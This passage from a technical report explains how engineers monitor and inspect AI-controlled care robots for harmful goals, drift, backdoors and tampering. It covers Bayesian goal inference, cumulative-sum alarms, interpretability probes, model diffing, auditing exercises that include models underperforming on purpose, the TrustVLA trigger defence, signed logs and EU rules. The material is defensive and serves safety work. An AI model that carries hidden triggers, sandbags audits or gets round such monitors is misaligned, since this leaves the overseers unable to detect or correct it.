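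A monitor can also work backwards from what the robot does to the goal that best explains it. For each candidate goal, it estimates how likely a robot with that goal would be to act as this one did. Bayes' theorem then gives

new odds of harmful goal = old odds × P(action | harmful goal) / P(action | protective goal)

In the earlier example of the dark shape on the floor, the detour was better by 15 points for a robot that protects the resident, and the direct route was better by 15 points for one whose only goal is to keep the call alarm silent. Real behaviour varies, so suppose a robot with a gap of that size takes its better route 75% of the time. The direct route is then three times as likely from a robot with the harmful goal (75%) as from a protective one (25%).

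Suppose also that the probability of the harmful goal starts at 0.001, which is odds of 1 to 999. After seven independent encounters in which the robot takes the direct route, the odds are

3⁷ / 999 = 2,187 / 999 ≈ 2.19

which is a probability of 2.19 / 3.19, or about 0.69. After ten such encounters, it would be 0.98.

Each detour divides the odds that the robot has the harmful goal by three, which cancels the evidence from one direct route. A robot with the harmful goal would still take the detour a quarter of the time, so it would take about fourteen encounters, on average, to collect this much evidence.

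Watching the robot provides no evidence about which goal it has when both goals make the same action equally likely. On a quiet night, a robot with either goal is equally likely to coax the resident back into the chair, so the odds are multiplied by 1. After a thousand such nights, the probability of the harmful goal is still 0.001. Like testers, the monitor needs situations in which the two goals would lead to different actions, but it has to wait for them to occur.

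The calculation can also make the monitor more confident than the evidence justifies. A VLA may send thirty commands a second, and seven commands in a row usually reflect one choice of route. Counting them as seven separate observations would make a single walk across the room look like proof of a harmful goal. A monitor that considers only two goals will also mistake poor vision in the dark for the harmful one. Its list of possible explanations therefore has to include faulty perception, and it can't detect a goal that is missing from the list.

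In this example, collecting the evidence can also hurt people. If each dark shape has a 30% chance of being a person, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the seven the robot walked over was a person. It is better to observe choices that reveal the robot's goal without hurting anyone, such as whether it leaves the call button within reach when it tidies the bedside table.

The operator can stop the robot before the harmful goal becomes more likely than not. If leaving a harmful robot running is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, it makes sense to stop the robot once the probability of the harmful goal passes about 0.02. Three direct routes in a row raise it to about 0.026. But a robot with the protective goal would also take the direct route three times in a row 1.6% of the time, so a large fleet would have many needless stops.

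### Detecting slow drift

A robot's behavior may drift without any single action being strange enough to set off an alarm. A cumulative sum, which factories have long used to monitor production, adds up small deviations until the total is noticeable.

Take the earlier case in which the care robot's average passing distance falls from 60 to 55 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 10. After each pass at a distance of d centimetres, the monitor updates a running total S:

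new S = max(0, old S + 60 − d − 2.5)

The 2.5 is an allowance, set at half the change the maker wants to detect. While the robot behaves normally, an average pass lowers the total by 2.5, but never below zero. If the average distance falls to 55, each pass raises the total by 2.5 on average until it reaches the alarm threshold.

| Alarm rule | Average passes between false alarms | Average passes to detect a fall to 55 cm |
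|---|---|---|
| Any single pass below 30 cm | About 740 | About 160 |
| Cumulative sum above 80 | About 740 | About 29 |
| Cumulative sum above 120 | About 5,700 | About 45 |

These figures assume that passes are independent and that distances follow a bell curve. The figures for the cumulative sums also rely on a standard approximation. At twenty passes a night, the single-pass rule would take eight nights to detect the change, while a cumulative sum with the same false-alarm rate would take about a night and a half. Raising the threshold to 120 makes false alarms almost eight times rarer and delays detection by less than a night.

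The comparison has to use the robot's passing distance at delivery as the baseline. If the maker resets the "normal" distance every month, a robot that moves one centimetre closer each month will always be within the 2.5-centimetre allowance. After two years, it will pass at 36 centimetres without any sustained build-up in the total. If the baseline stayed at the original 60 centimetres, the average would exceed the allowance by the third month.

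The distances should also come from a sensor that doesn't depend on the robot's recognition of people. Otherwise, if the robot mistook a resident for furniture and passed close by, the pass wouldn't be recorded. An alarm alone wouldn't show that the robot had changed, because the average distance would also fall if the resident got used to the robot and walked closer to it.

### False alarms in a large fleet

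When harmful changes are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate monitor are false. Suppose one robot in a fleet of 1,000 has changed. A monitor that detects 99% of changed robots and wrongly flags 1% of unchanged ones would probably flag that robot, along with about ten unchanged ones.

| | Robots | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 1 | 0.99 |
| Unchanged | 999 | 9.99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.98 |

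Only about 9% of the alarms (0.99 / 10.98) are true. If the monitor makes this judgement every night, staff will deal with about ten false alarms a night across the fleet. They may start to ignore the monitor or ask the manufacturer to make it less sensitive, as Uber did when it delayed its test car's emergency braking.

Published precision figures can be misleading when harmful plans are much rarer in use than in the test. In the PROTEA test, Grok-3-mini's precision with whole plans was 92.9%. If half the plans had been harmful, its results would mean that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates in a home where one plan in a thousand was harmful, only about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. Similarly, a failure detector set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs would average one false alarm a night on a robot that successfully completed twenty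 tasks a night.

A second check helps most if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If the operator rechecks every flagged robot with an equally accurate, independent monitor, on average about 0.98 changed robots and 0.10 unchanged ones remain flagged, so about 91% of the remaining alarms are true. Two monitors that use the same camera may make the same mistake in a dark corridor, and the second would then add much less. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports on a *Science Robotics* paper that recommends safety checks at several stages, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system. This is more likely to work if the checks use different evidence.

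### Warning time and the speed of harm

An alarm prevents an injury only if the robot can respond in time. The distance a moving robot covers before it stops is

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

A robot that walks at 1 metre per second and can slow by 2 metres per second each second needs 0.35 metres to stop if its monitor has a delay of 0.1 seconds. In the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, Robometer, a monitor that uses a large vision-language model, took about 0.55 seconds for each reading. With that delay, the robot needs 0.80 metres. If the resident steps out 0.60 metres ahead, only the faster monitor can prevent the collision.

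A monitor that computes quickly can still detect a failure late, because it may need time to gather evidence. The progress probe takes a few hundred-thousandths of a second to compute, but on average it detected failures 60% of the way through the task. That figure includes the time before anything went wrong, so the delay between a failure starting and its detection is shorter. VLA-FAIL smooths its measure of disagreement between plans to avoid false alarms, so a new disagreement takes about seven plans to reach half its full effect. If the robot made a new plan every second, that would take about seven seconds. A frail person who loses their balance can hit the floor in about one second.

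Plan checkers have more time because they can hold back a step before it starts. They are better at catching harm that begins with a bad decision, such as locking a door, than harm that arises during a movement. Goal inference and cumulative sums use evidence from many encounters, so they may prevent later injuries but not one about to happen.

For a sudden shove or collision, the robot has to rely on sensors that directly detect nearby people or contact, and on speed and force limits in the motor layer. These can work whatever goal the robot has, provided nobody has tampered with them.

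Stopping the robot can also cause harm. If it freezes while helping a resident out of a chair, it could leave them half standing with nothing to hold, and if it lets go, it could drop them. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate monitors together with the interventions they trigger, not only on how well they predict failure. For the care robot, that means testing each alarm while a dummy is leaning on the robot's arm.

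## Looking inside the model for a changed goal

A robot that protects the resident and one that only keeps the resident seated behave alike on a quiet night, but their networks may differ. If engineers could find where a network represents its goal, they might discover a wrong goal before a fire alarm exposed it. They would need access to the network's weights and internal activity, which a maker has for its own models but may not have for a planner it rents from another company.

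### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

As a network processes an image and an instruction, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal activity. A probe turns that list into one reading, usually with the formula

reading = w · x + b

where x is the activity, w sets how much each number in it counts, and b is a constant. To build a probe for "a person is near", engineers record x in many scenes, label each scene, and choose the w and b that make the readings match the labels. Because shifting x along w raises the reading, engineers call w a direction.

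A probe can detect only what somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild x from a large set of features, with only a few active at once:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Most f values are zero. Engineers work out what a feature represents by looking at the scenes that activate it. In the care robot, they would want to investigate a feature that became active whenever the robot blocked a doorway.

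In steering, engineers shift the model's activity along a direction while the robot works to test whether this changes its behaviour. If raising the "person is near" reading makes the robot slow down in an empty room, the robot probably uses that information to set its speed.

### Directions for speed, position and movement

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found directions in VLAs that correspond to ordinary words. They identified which words different parts of the network favoured, then grouped the parts linked to words such as "fast", "slow" and "up". In simulation, strengthening the "fast" group moved the arm about 28% farther on average than strengthening the "slow" group.

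The results on a physical arm were less consistent. When the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, the "low" group produced the lowest paths, but the "high" group made little difference. "Slow" and "fast" showed the same pattern in the speed test, where the arm carried out only the unaltered commands and the researchers compared them with the commands that steering would have produced. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast.

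Probes can also read the position of a robot's hand. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues trained probes on four VLAs in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The scores for hand position ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probes were less accurate for the robot's next action, especially in data from physical robots.

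They then used the probes for steering. When a reading goes outside an allowed range, their method makes the smallest change that brings it back:

change in x = (limit − reading) × w / |w|²

If the reading is 7, the limit is 5 and |w|² is 4, the change is −0.5w, which lowers the reading by 2.

On a physical arm, π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by its handle in 14% of 50 runs without steering and 74% with it. When asked to choose something for a blender, it took a banana instead of a metal fork in 52% of runs without steering and in all 50 with it. Rewording the instruction instead of steering was less effective, with 46% for the handle and 40% for the banana. Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

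A VLA's activity can also contain information about what a movement will do. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated task with two mugs and two plates. At 404 moments, they tried 32 candidate movements and recorded how each one moved the mugs. They then trained a probe to predict how the mugs would move from the model's activity and the candidate movement. In runs it had not been trained on, the probe scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on the same scale.

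This is close to h, the expected injury from an action, in the simplified decision rule. A maker could try to train a similar probe on movements near a dummy and use it to reject any movement likely to knock the dummy over. But mug positions are easy to measure in a simulator, while examples of injuries are scarce and nobody should create them on purpose.

### Information that the robot has but doesn't use

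A probe can read something accurately even if it has almost no effect on the robot's actions. Suppose g is 1 if the instruction allows a task and −1 if it forbids it, and s is 1 if the robot usually does that task in the present scene. The robot does the task whenever

0.05g + 0.95s

is above zero. A probe can read g perfectly, because g is there in the activity. Yet if the instruction forbids the task and the scene suggests it, the total is −0.05 + 0.95 = 0.90, and the robot goes ahead.

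*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar gap in real VLAs. In five models, probes identified the kind of instruction the model had received more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. An engineer who relied on the probe could conclude that the model had registered the prohibition, and wrongly expect it to obey.

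Instructions mattered more when the scene allowed several tasks. In one group of such scenes, leaving the instruction blank cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. A probe may therefore predict behaviour well in some scenes and badly in others.

Steering can fail for a related reason. Jeong and colleagues tried to raise the gripper by shifting the model's activity along the direction that best indicated the gripper's current height, but it moved down 4.2 millimetres. When they also accounted for how the model converts activity into movement, the gripper rose 9.8 millimetres.

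A probe can also learn a proxy for the concept it is meant to detect. If the resident was seated in every training scene labelled "safe", a probe for safety may be detecting whether the resident is seated. It would then wrongly indicate that a robot whose goal was to keep the resident seated was attending to safety. Engineers need scenes in which staying seated is unsafe, such as a fire, both to train the probe and to test the robot.

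Grant and colleagues faced this problem with objects and their usual places, which occur together in training. They recorded activity during one task from the part of π0.5 that generates movements, then inserted it during another task instead of steering one feature. Across 1,968 simulated runs, the arm followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time. The effect was much weaker in two other VLAs, at 52.1% and 57.0%.

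In a test on a physical arm, the researchers recorded the model's activity and then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. When they inserted the recording into the model, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, whereas it went to the new position when the model was unaltered. The recorded activity therefore specified a place in the room rather than the goal of picking up that object.

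They also found that sparse autoencoders can leave out essential information. When the researchers averaged π0.5's activity across the steps of a planned movement, one type of autoencoder rebuilt more than 95% of the variation. But when they put the rebuilt activity back into the model, π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it. An inspector could likewise miss the part that matters despite having an almost complete description of a network's activity.

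### Reading a target or a purpose

Researchers have had some success reading a robot's current task from its model's internal activity. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues identified the task 76.4% of the time from the part that processes images and language, and 62.6% from the part that generates movements. In four of five VLA designs, they could also make the model choose a task without any instruction by changing its activity where the instruction would normally be. This is good evidence that the activity helps select the task.

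The blender experiment also suggests that a VLA represents which object it will take. But when Jeong and colleagues steered their model towards or away from one of the mugs, its path shifted by a few centimetres and it still went to the same mug. Steering may have worked in the blender experiment because that model already chose each object about half the time, so a little steering was enough to change its choice.

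None of these studies read out the purpose of an action. If the care robot reaches for the resident's walking frame, it may be clearing a path for them or making sure they can't leave, but the target is the frame either way. To identify the purpose, researchers would have to find activity that differed between the two cases, show that changing it altered what the robot did next, and show that it predicted the robot's behaviour in new situations.

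A VLA that mostly copies movements may contain no goal to find, so a language-model planner is a better place to look. None of these VLA studies reported testing a direction representing people or injury, so they don't show whether a robot's concern for people can be located.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Engineers can narrow the search by comparing a new version with an older one and looking only at what training changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a simple way to do this for language models. A model gives every possible next word, or part of a word, a score before it converts the scores to probabilities. The method has four steps:

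1. Give both versions the same passages of ordinary text.
2. At each point in the text, subtract the old version's score for every possible next word from the new version's score.
3. Keep a fixed number of words whose scores rose most at that point.
4. Count how often each word makes the list, and rank the words by that count.

Suppose an update has made the care robot's planner more inclined to lock doors. In a passage about gardening, the word "lock" might score 1.5 higher than before. If the other scores stay the same, this multiplies the word's odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so a chance of 1 in 100,000 becomes about 4.5 in 100,000. Nobody would notice this by reading the planner's answers. But if "lock" appears on the list at thousands of points in unrelated text, it will rank near the top.

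Kocher and colleagues tested the method on models with many planted biases. Without any hints, it found words related to more than a third of the biases, but most did not show up. The method needs only the models' output scores, so a maker could use it on a rented planner if the supplier provides those scores for both versions.

Other methods compare the models' internal activity or their weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several on the same backdoors, which they had put into a language model with 4 billion parameters. Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds the directions that training changed most, and translates these into words. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one of the first ten words described the hidden behaviour.

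This score is useful for comparing methods, but it isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An inspector without that knowledge would have to read lists of words from many layers and notice that "whale", for instance, didn't belong.

Each method also missed some backdoors. When Petrowitsch and colleagues made the altered model behave like the original on ordinary text, comparisons of outputs and activity often missed the backdoor, but the weight comparison was mostly unaffected. A different alteration hid backdoors from the weight comparison but not from the other methods.

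These studies compared language models, so their methods apply most directly to the robot's planner. Many VLAs produce movements instead of words. A maker could give both versions of a VLA the same recorded images and compare the resulting movements, but a list of changed joint angles would be much harder to interpret than a list of words.

### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers have staged auditing exercises to test whether inspection works when the inspectors aren't told what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Kocher and colleagues note that there were 52 planted biases to uncover, and that success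 was not guaranteed even after tens of hours of work.

Another, harder exercise used five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditing team classified only one of the five correctly. A robot maker would usually face this kind of problem, since it wouldn't know in advance whether anything was wrong.

Access makes a large difference for automated auditors too. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model judge whether somebody had trained another model for harmful use. It audited each of eight harmful and five harmless models 20 times with every combination of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models.

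| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the old and new versions | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both versions | 20.3% |
| All tools, including adaptable safety tests | 56.2% |

With 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm, so the percentages are less precise than they look. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with all the tools fell to 6.2%. This was partly because some training meant to be harmless had slightly weakened the models' safeguards, which the auditor could detect. A care robot's maker would want to know about such side effects even if they were unintended.

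All these exercises may be easier than real inspections. Kocher and colleagues discuss an objection by Minder and colleagues that models trained on a narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. For example, a model trained only on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text unrelated to food. Ordinary training covers many subjects, which dilutes such traces.

Diff Mining still works when specialised text is diluted with some ordinary text. It did better than an earlier method by Minder and colleagues at every mixture tested, including one with two parts ordinary text to one part specialised text. But a month of a care robot's experience might contain thousands of harmless chores for every episode that affected its goal. Detection rates from models with planted objectives are therefore probably higher than those to expect for robots that learn on the job.

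### TrustVLA

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that inspects a VLA's activity while the robot works. Unlike the failure detectors described earlier, it looks for signs that something in the camera image has triggered a backdoor.

For each small patch of the image, TrustVLA calculates

uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the number of outputs the model can choose from and E is a measure of the evidence it has gathered for them. Normally, uncertainty varies across the image. If V is 1,000 and two patches have an E of 2,000 and 8,000, their uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.10. Suppose a trigger adds 100,000 to both. The uncertainties become 0.0096 and 0.0091, and the difference almost disappears.

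TrustVLA combines this sign with two others and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set from normal runs. It then covers small areas of the image one at a time, up to about 6% of the whole. If covering an area brings the total back to normal, TrustVLA fills that area with plausible background and the robot continues. If no area does, the system enters a fail-safe mode.

In simulation, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with a trigger for one type of backdoor, and all 2,000 for the persistent type that Zhou and colleagues designed to survive retraining. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs with each type. The triggers reduced the success rate to zero without the defence, but TrustVLA kept it between 84.0% and 97.6%, depending on the tasks and the backdoor.

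Recovery was less complete on a physical arm. Without the trigger, the model succeeded in 17 of 30 runs on one task and 28 of 30 on another. The trigger, a purple block, cut success to 1 of 30 on each task, and TrustVLA raised it to 15 and 24, respectively.

Fu and colleagues assume that the user can read the model's internal activity, that its weights stay fixed, that normal runs are available for setting the threshold, and that the trigger occupies a small, separate part of the image. They make no claim about spoken triggers, triggers that are inseparable from the objects the robot needs, or attackers who find a way to imitate normal activity. In a small test of such imitation, TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs in each of two versions of the attack.

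Like VLA-FAIL's distance check, TrustVLA probably wouldn't detect a wrong goal learned in training, because the robot would have that goal during the normal runs too.

As with *SAFE*, the maker would have to reset the threshold after every update to the weights. Using too few normal runs to reset it would cause false alarms. When Fu and colleagues reset the threshold using stored measurements, the false-alarm rate was 17.2% with five normal examples and 2.5% with forty.

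### When every update changes the internals

Ordinary learning also changes a model's weights and activity, so finding a change is little evidence that the robot's goal has changed. Häon and colleagues compared a VLA with a version further trained for one type of robot. The most significant differences were almost entirely in the parts linked to movement commands. A harmful change to how the robot moves could affect those parts too.

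Controls can help separate harmless change from harmful change. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods often ranked the trigger near the top in the backdoored model, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The high ranking therefore showed only that the model had learned to notice the trigger, not that the trigger set off anything harmful.

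The same problem would arise with the care robot after its resident started using a wheelchair. Within weeks, an update would change how the robot processes wheelchairs. Comparing the model before and after the update might reveal this change, but not whether the robot had learned to make way for the wheelchair or to push it aside.

Updates can also make old probes misleading. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a direction could shift between models and tasks and over time. Suppose an update rotates the direction for "a person is near" by 60 degrees without changing the signal's strength. The old probe now picks up only half of the signal (cos 60°), so the robot seems to have become worse at noticing people. A probe trained on the new version would pick up all of it. Engineers could then check whether steering along the new direction still slows the robot down.

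A maker that updates its robots often could compare each update with earlier ones that passed behavioural tests. This could expose a sudden change, such as one caused by tampering. Comparing the update with the version originally delivered would show slow drift more clearly, but the drift would be mixed in with everything harmless the robot had learned since.

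## Tracing a change to its cause and responding to it

Comparing two versions of the care robot's model can show what training changed, but not which experience produced the change or who approved it. Investigators need records to find that out, and the maker has to start keeping them when it delivers the robot, because nobody can reconstruct most of them after an accident.

### Fingerprints, signatures and start-up checks

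A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a number that a computer calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits. Changing one weight even slightly changes about half of those digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A maker who recorded the fingerprint of the weights at delivery can check years later whether the file has changed.

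A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The maker combines the fingerprint with a secret key to produce the signature, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who copies the public key from the robot cannot use it to create signatures.

The robot can run these checks in sequence when it starts up. Permanent code in a chip checks the first program, that program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the control software and the weights. If a check fails, the robot can stay still. This would stop an attacker who had only swapped the weights file, but not one who had stolen the secret key or tampered with the training data before the maker signed the model.

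A start-up check also can't detect later changes in the robot's working memory. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulation that an attacker can alter a deployed model's weights in memory, without retraining it, while the model still succeeds at its normal tasks.

The robot could repeat the check while it works. A model with 3 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 6 gigabytes, so a computer that processes 1 gigabyte per second could check it in six seconds. But an attacker who controls that computer can make it report the expected fingerprint, so a separate chip should do the calculation.

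The fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover stored memories or instructions, which can also change what the robot does, so a maker needs fingerprints of those too.

### A log for a robot that changes every night

Fingerprints work best for files that should never change. If the care robot updates its weights every night, its fingerprint will stop matching the original, whether the learning was sound or somebody secretly made another change. The size of the difference doesn't help tell these cases apart, because changing one weight alters the fingerprint as much as retraining the whole model does.

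The maker therefore needs to know which fingerprint to expect each morning. This is fairly easy if a central computer does the learning, as in the two robot fleets described earlier, because the maker can sign each new version and the robots can reject everything else. It is harder if the robot updates its own weights, because a signature from a key stored on the robot shows only that somebody or something with access to that key produced the file.

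A log can connect each new version to everything that went into it.

| What the log records | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the new version and its parent, the version it came from | Whether the chain of versions has a gap |
| The training data and the source of each recording | Which experience the update used |
| The success labels, and any model or code that produced them | Which behaviour the update favoured |
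| The training program and its settings | How to repeat the update |
| Stored memories and standing instructions | What else could have changed the robot's behaviour |
| Test results, time and approver | Who accepted the version, and on what evidence |

The log needs protection too, since an attacker could edit it to hide a change. One common method links the entries:

fingerprint of entry n = H(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

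Here H is the method that calculates fingerprints. If somebody edits entry 50, its fingerprint and every later one change. An attacker who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the maker should send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. An edited log would then no longer match the auditor's copy of the fingerprint.

Linking the log entries protects them from later changes but doesn't make them true. If an operator marks a failed attempt as a success, the log will keep the wrong label.

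With a complete log, engineers can rerun an update from the parent version, using the recorded data, labels and settings. If the result has the same fingerprint as the robot's version, the recorded training fully accounts for the new weights. Even a correct rerun may give slightly different weights, because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Engineers may therefore need to rerun the update several times and check whether the robot's weights fall within the normal variation.

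Repeating the update helps to distinguish two kinds of tampering. If somebody altered the weights after training, the repeat should produce a model without the alteration. If somebody altered the training data, the repeat will reproduce the harmful behaviour because it uses the same altered data.

Investigators also need to know which robot each record belongs to. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory standard under which every humanoid would have a unique, tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

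### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will make some of these records compulsory. It will apply from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Until then, a 2006 directive applies.

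The Regulation requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover the five years after each upload.

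The Regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which would include a robot that learns on the job. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep these data available for a year. The machine's learning must not change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. According to a European Parliament summary, outside assessment is compulsory for safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.

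The rule on learned changes effectively forbids harmful drift. To obey it, a maker must know which changes are harmful, and the tests and monitors described earlier can only partly show that.

The record-keeping rules require less than the log described above. The five-year rule covers "safety software", and a maker might argue that a policy for fetching water is ordinary task software, even though it determines how closely the robot passes the resident. Decision data has to be kept for only one year, which is too short if drift takes two years to become noticeable. The logging rules don't mention training data, success labels or archived weights. Under these rules, the logs serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, so the rules don't give the care home a right to see them.

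The definition of "substantial modification" may also matter when someone has to establish what kind of change occurred. It means a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. Some kinds of tampering could meet this definition, but drift from planned learning probably would not.

More detailed guidance is coming in prEN 50742, a draft European standard on protecting machinery against corruption. It covers tracing logs, evidence collection and cryptography, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

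The EU's AI Act was going to add its own duties for high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. Only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to high-risk AI that falls under the Act because it is part of a machine. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

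Those rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP cautions that the rules' effect will depend on their exact wording. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's requirements for learning machines will apply from January 2027.

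The AI Act may impose additional duties for some care robots. It treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use in its own right, and the main requirements for such uses apply from 2 December 2027. If a maker sells the robot as a medical device, the Act's high-risk requirements may apply to it directly from 2 August 2028, because the Omnibus removed only machinery from their direct application.

### Replaying the fire alarm

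Suppose a fire alarm sounds one night and the care robot holds the resident in the armchair. A nurse stops the robot and gets the resident out. The maker has the robot's sensor recordings from that night, along with an archive of the original version (number 0) and 400 nightly updates.

The investigators first need to find out whether the model was responsible. They run a copy of that night's version on the recorded images, sounds and memories. If its commands clearly differ from those the robot's motors received, something outside the archived version probably intervened. Somebody may have altered the weights in working memory, or sent commands straight to the motors, which Laflamme's takeover of the Unitree robot would have allowed.

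Recorded inputs are reliable only for the opening moments, because once another version moves differently, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would see. To follow the behaviour further, the investigators have to rebuild the scene in a simulator or in a room with a dummy, a recorded alarm and artificial smoke.

They then replay the scene with version 0. Suppose version 0 leads the dummy out in 19 of 20 trials, while the latest version holds the dummy in the chair in 18 of 20. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, so the behaviour must have developed after delivery.

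If version 0 had also held the dummy in the chair, the most likely explanation would be goal misgeneralisation, with "keep the resident seated" as the proxy goal. Alternatively, the robot might always have been poor at recognising smoke, or an attacker might have altered the model before release, as Zhou and colleagues assumed in their backdoor experiments.

Each replay has to include that version's memories and instructions. Investigators can also combine parts from different versions. If the robot holds the dummy in the chair when it runs the original weights with the latest memories, but leads it out when it runs the latest weights with the original memories, the memories are the likely cause.

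The investigators can find out when the behaviour began by testing at most nine versions instead of all 400, which takes 180 trials at 20 per version. They test version 200, which leads the dummy out, then version 300, which holds it in the chair. They keep halving the interval until they find, say, that version 212 leads the dummy out and version 213 does not.

Repeatedly halving the range of versions to search can make a gradual change look sudden. If the robot held the dummy in the chair in 10% of trials at version 100, 30% at version 200, 55% at version 300 and 80% at version 400, the search would end at a single version near the point where the rate passed 50%. Investigators should also test several evenly spaced versions and the ones on either side of the apparent change. In the section's main example, the rate jumps from 5% to 85% in one update.

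The log then shows whether anyone authorised update 213. Suppose the update has a valid signature, a recorded parent version and a named approver, and repeating the training from version 212 reproduces the behaviour. The recorded training would then be enough to explain the change, without anyone having altered the weights separately.

Next, the investigators check whether the behaviour depends on a cue that should be irrelevant to safety. They stage fires in other rooms, with different furniture and voices. If the robot holds the dummy in the chair only in a reconstruction of the original room, they can look for the cue by removing half of the objects at a time. With 32 objects, five rounds are enough if a single object is responsible. The search works only if the recordings captured the cue, which is a reason to preserve them immediately. In the example, the robot behaves the same way in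 every room.

Finally, the investigators correct the robot's labels. If its planner received "steam" instead of "smoke", they supply the right word and replay the scene. If the robot then leads the dummy out, the wrong label was at least part of the cause. A VLA without explicit labels is harder to test this way, though they can make the smoke more visible. In the example, the planner already had the correct labels for the smoke, the alarm and the person, so there was nothing to correct.

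The table shows the answers that would usually point to each cause.

| Question | Goal misgeneralisation | Misclassification | Drift | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first version do the same? | Yes | Yes, if recognition was always poor; no, if retraining changed it | No | Usually no; yes, if somebody altered the model before release |
| When did it begin? | In the original training | At delivery, or after an update that affected recognition | Gradually, over many updates | Often suddenly, at one update or between two recorded versions |
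| Did anyone authorise the change? | There was no later change | If there was a later change, usually yes | Yes | No, although a maker may have unknowingly approved an update that contained it |
| Does it depend on a cue? | It appears whenever staying seated is unsafe | It may depend on light, smoke or whatever hides an object | Usually not on one irrelevant cue | Often, if the attacker planted a backdoor |
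| Does correcting the labels remove it? | No | Yes, if the robot has labels that people can correct | No, unless the drift affected recognition | No, unless the attacker altered recognition |

Any single answer can mislead, so the pattern across all five questions is better evidence. For example, ordinary learning can change the robot suddenly after a large batch of unusual data, and a patient attacker can make tampering look gradual. The pattern can also show that the change had more than one cause.

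### Mixed causes

The fire-alarm example doesn't fully match any column. The change was authorised, which suggests drift, but it happened in one update, which suggests tampering. To explain this, the investigators have to examine the data behind update 213.

Suppose the update used 30 recordings labelled "success" in which an alarm sounded and the robot kept somebody seated. In 24 of them, staff were running the weekly alarm test, so staying seated was right. The other six came from real evacuations in another care home. According to that home's incident book, the robot had obstructed the staff, and its operators had first marked all six attempts as failures. Somebody then used one account to change all six labels to "success" within ten minutes.

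The investigators repeat the update from version 212 without the six evacuation recordings, and the robot leads the dummy out again. When they keep those six and remove the 24 alarm tests instead, it still holds the dummy in the chair. They run both updates several times in case random variation in training produced the difference. The false labels were therefore enough to cause the behaviour in this update, and the alarm tests alone were not.

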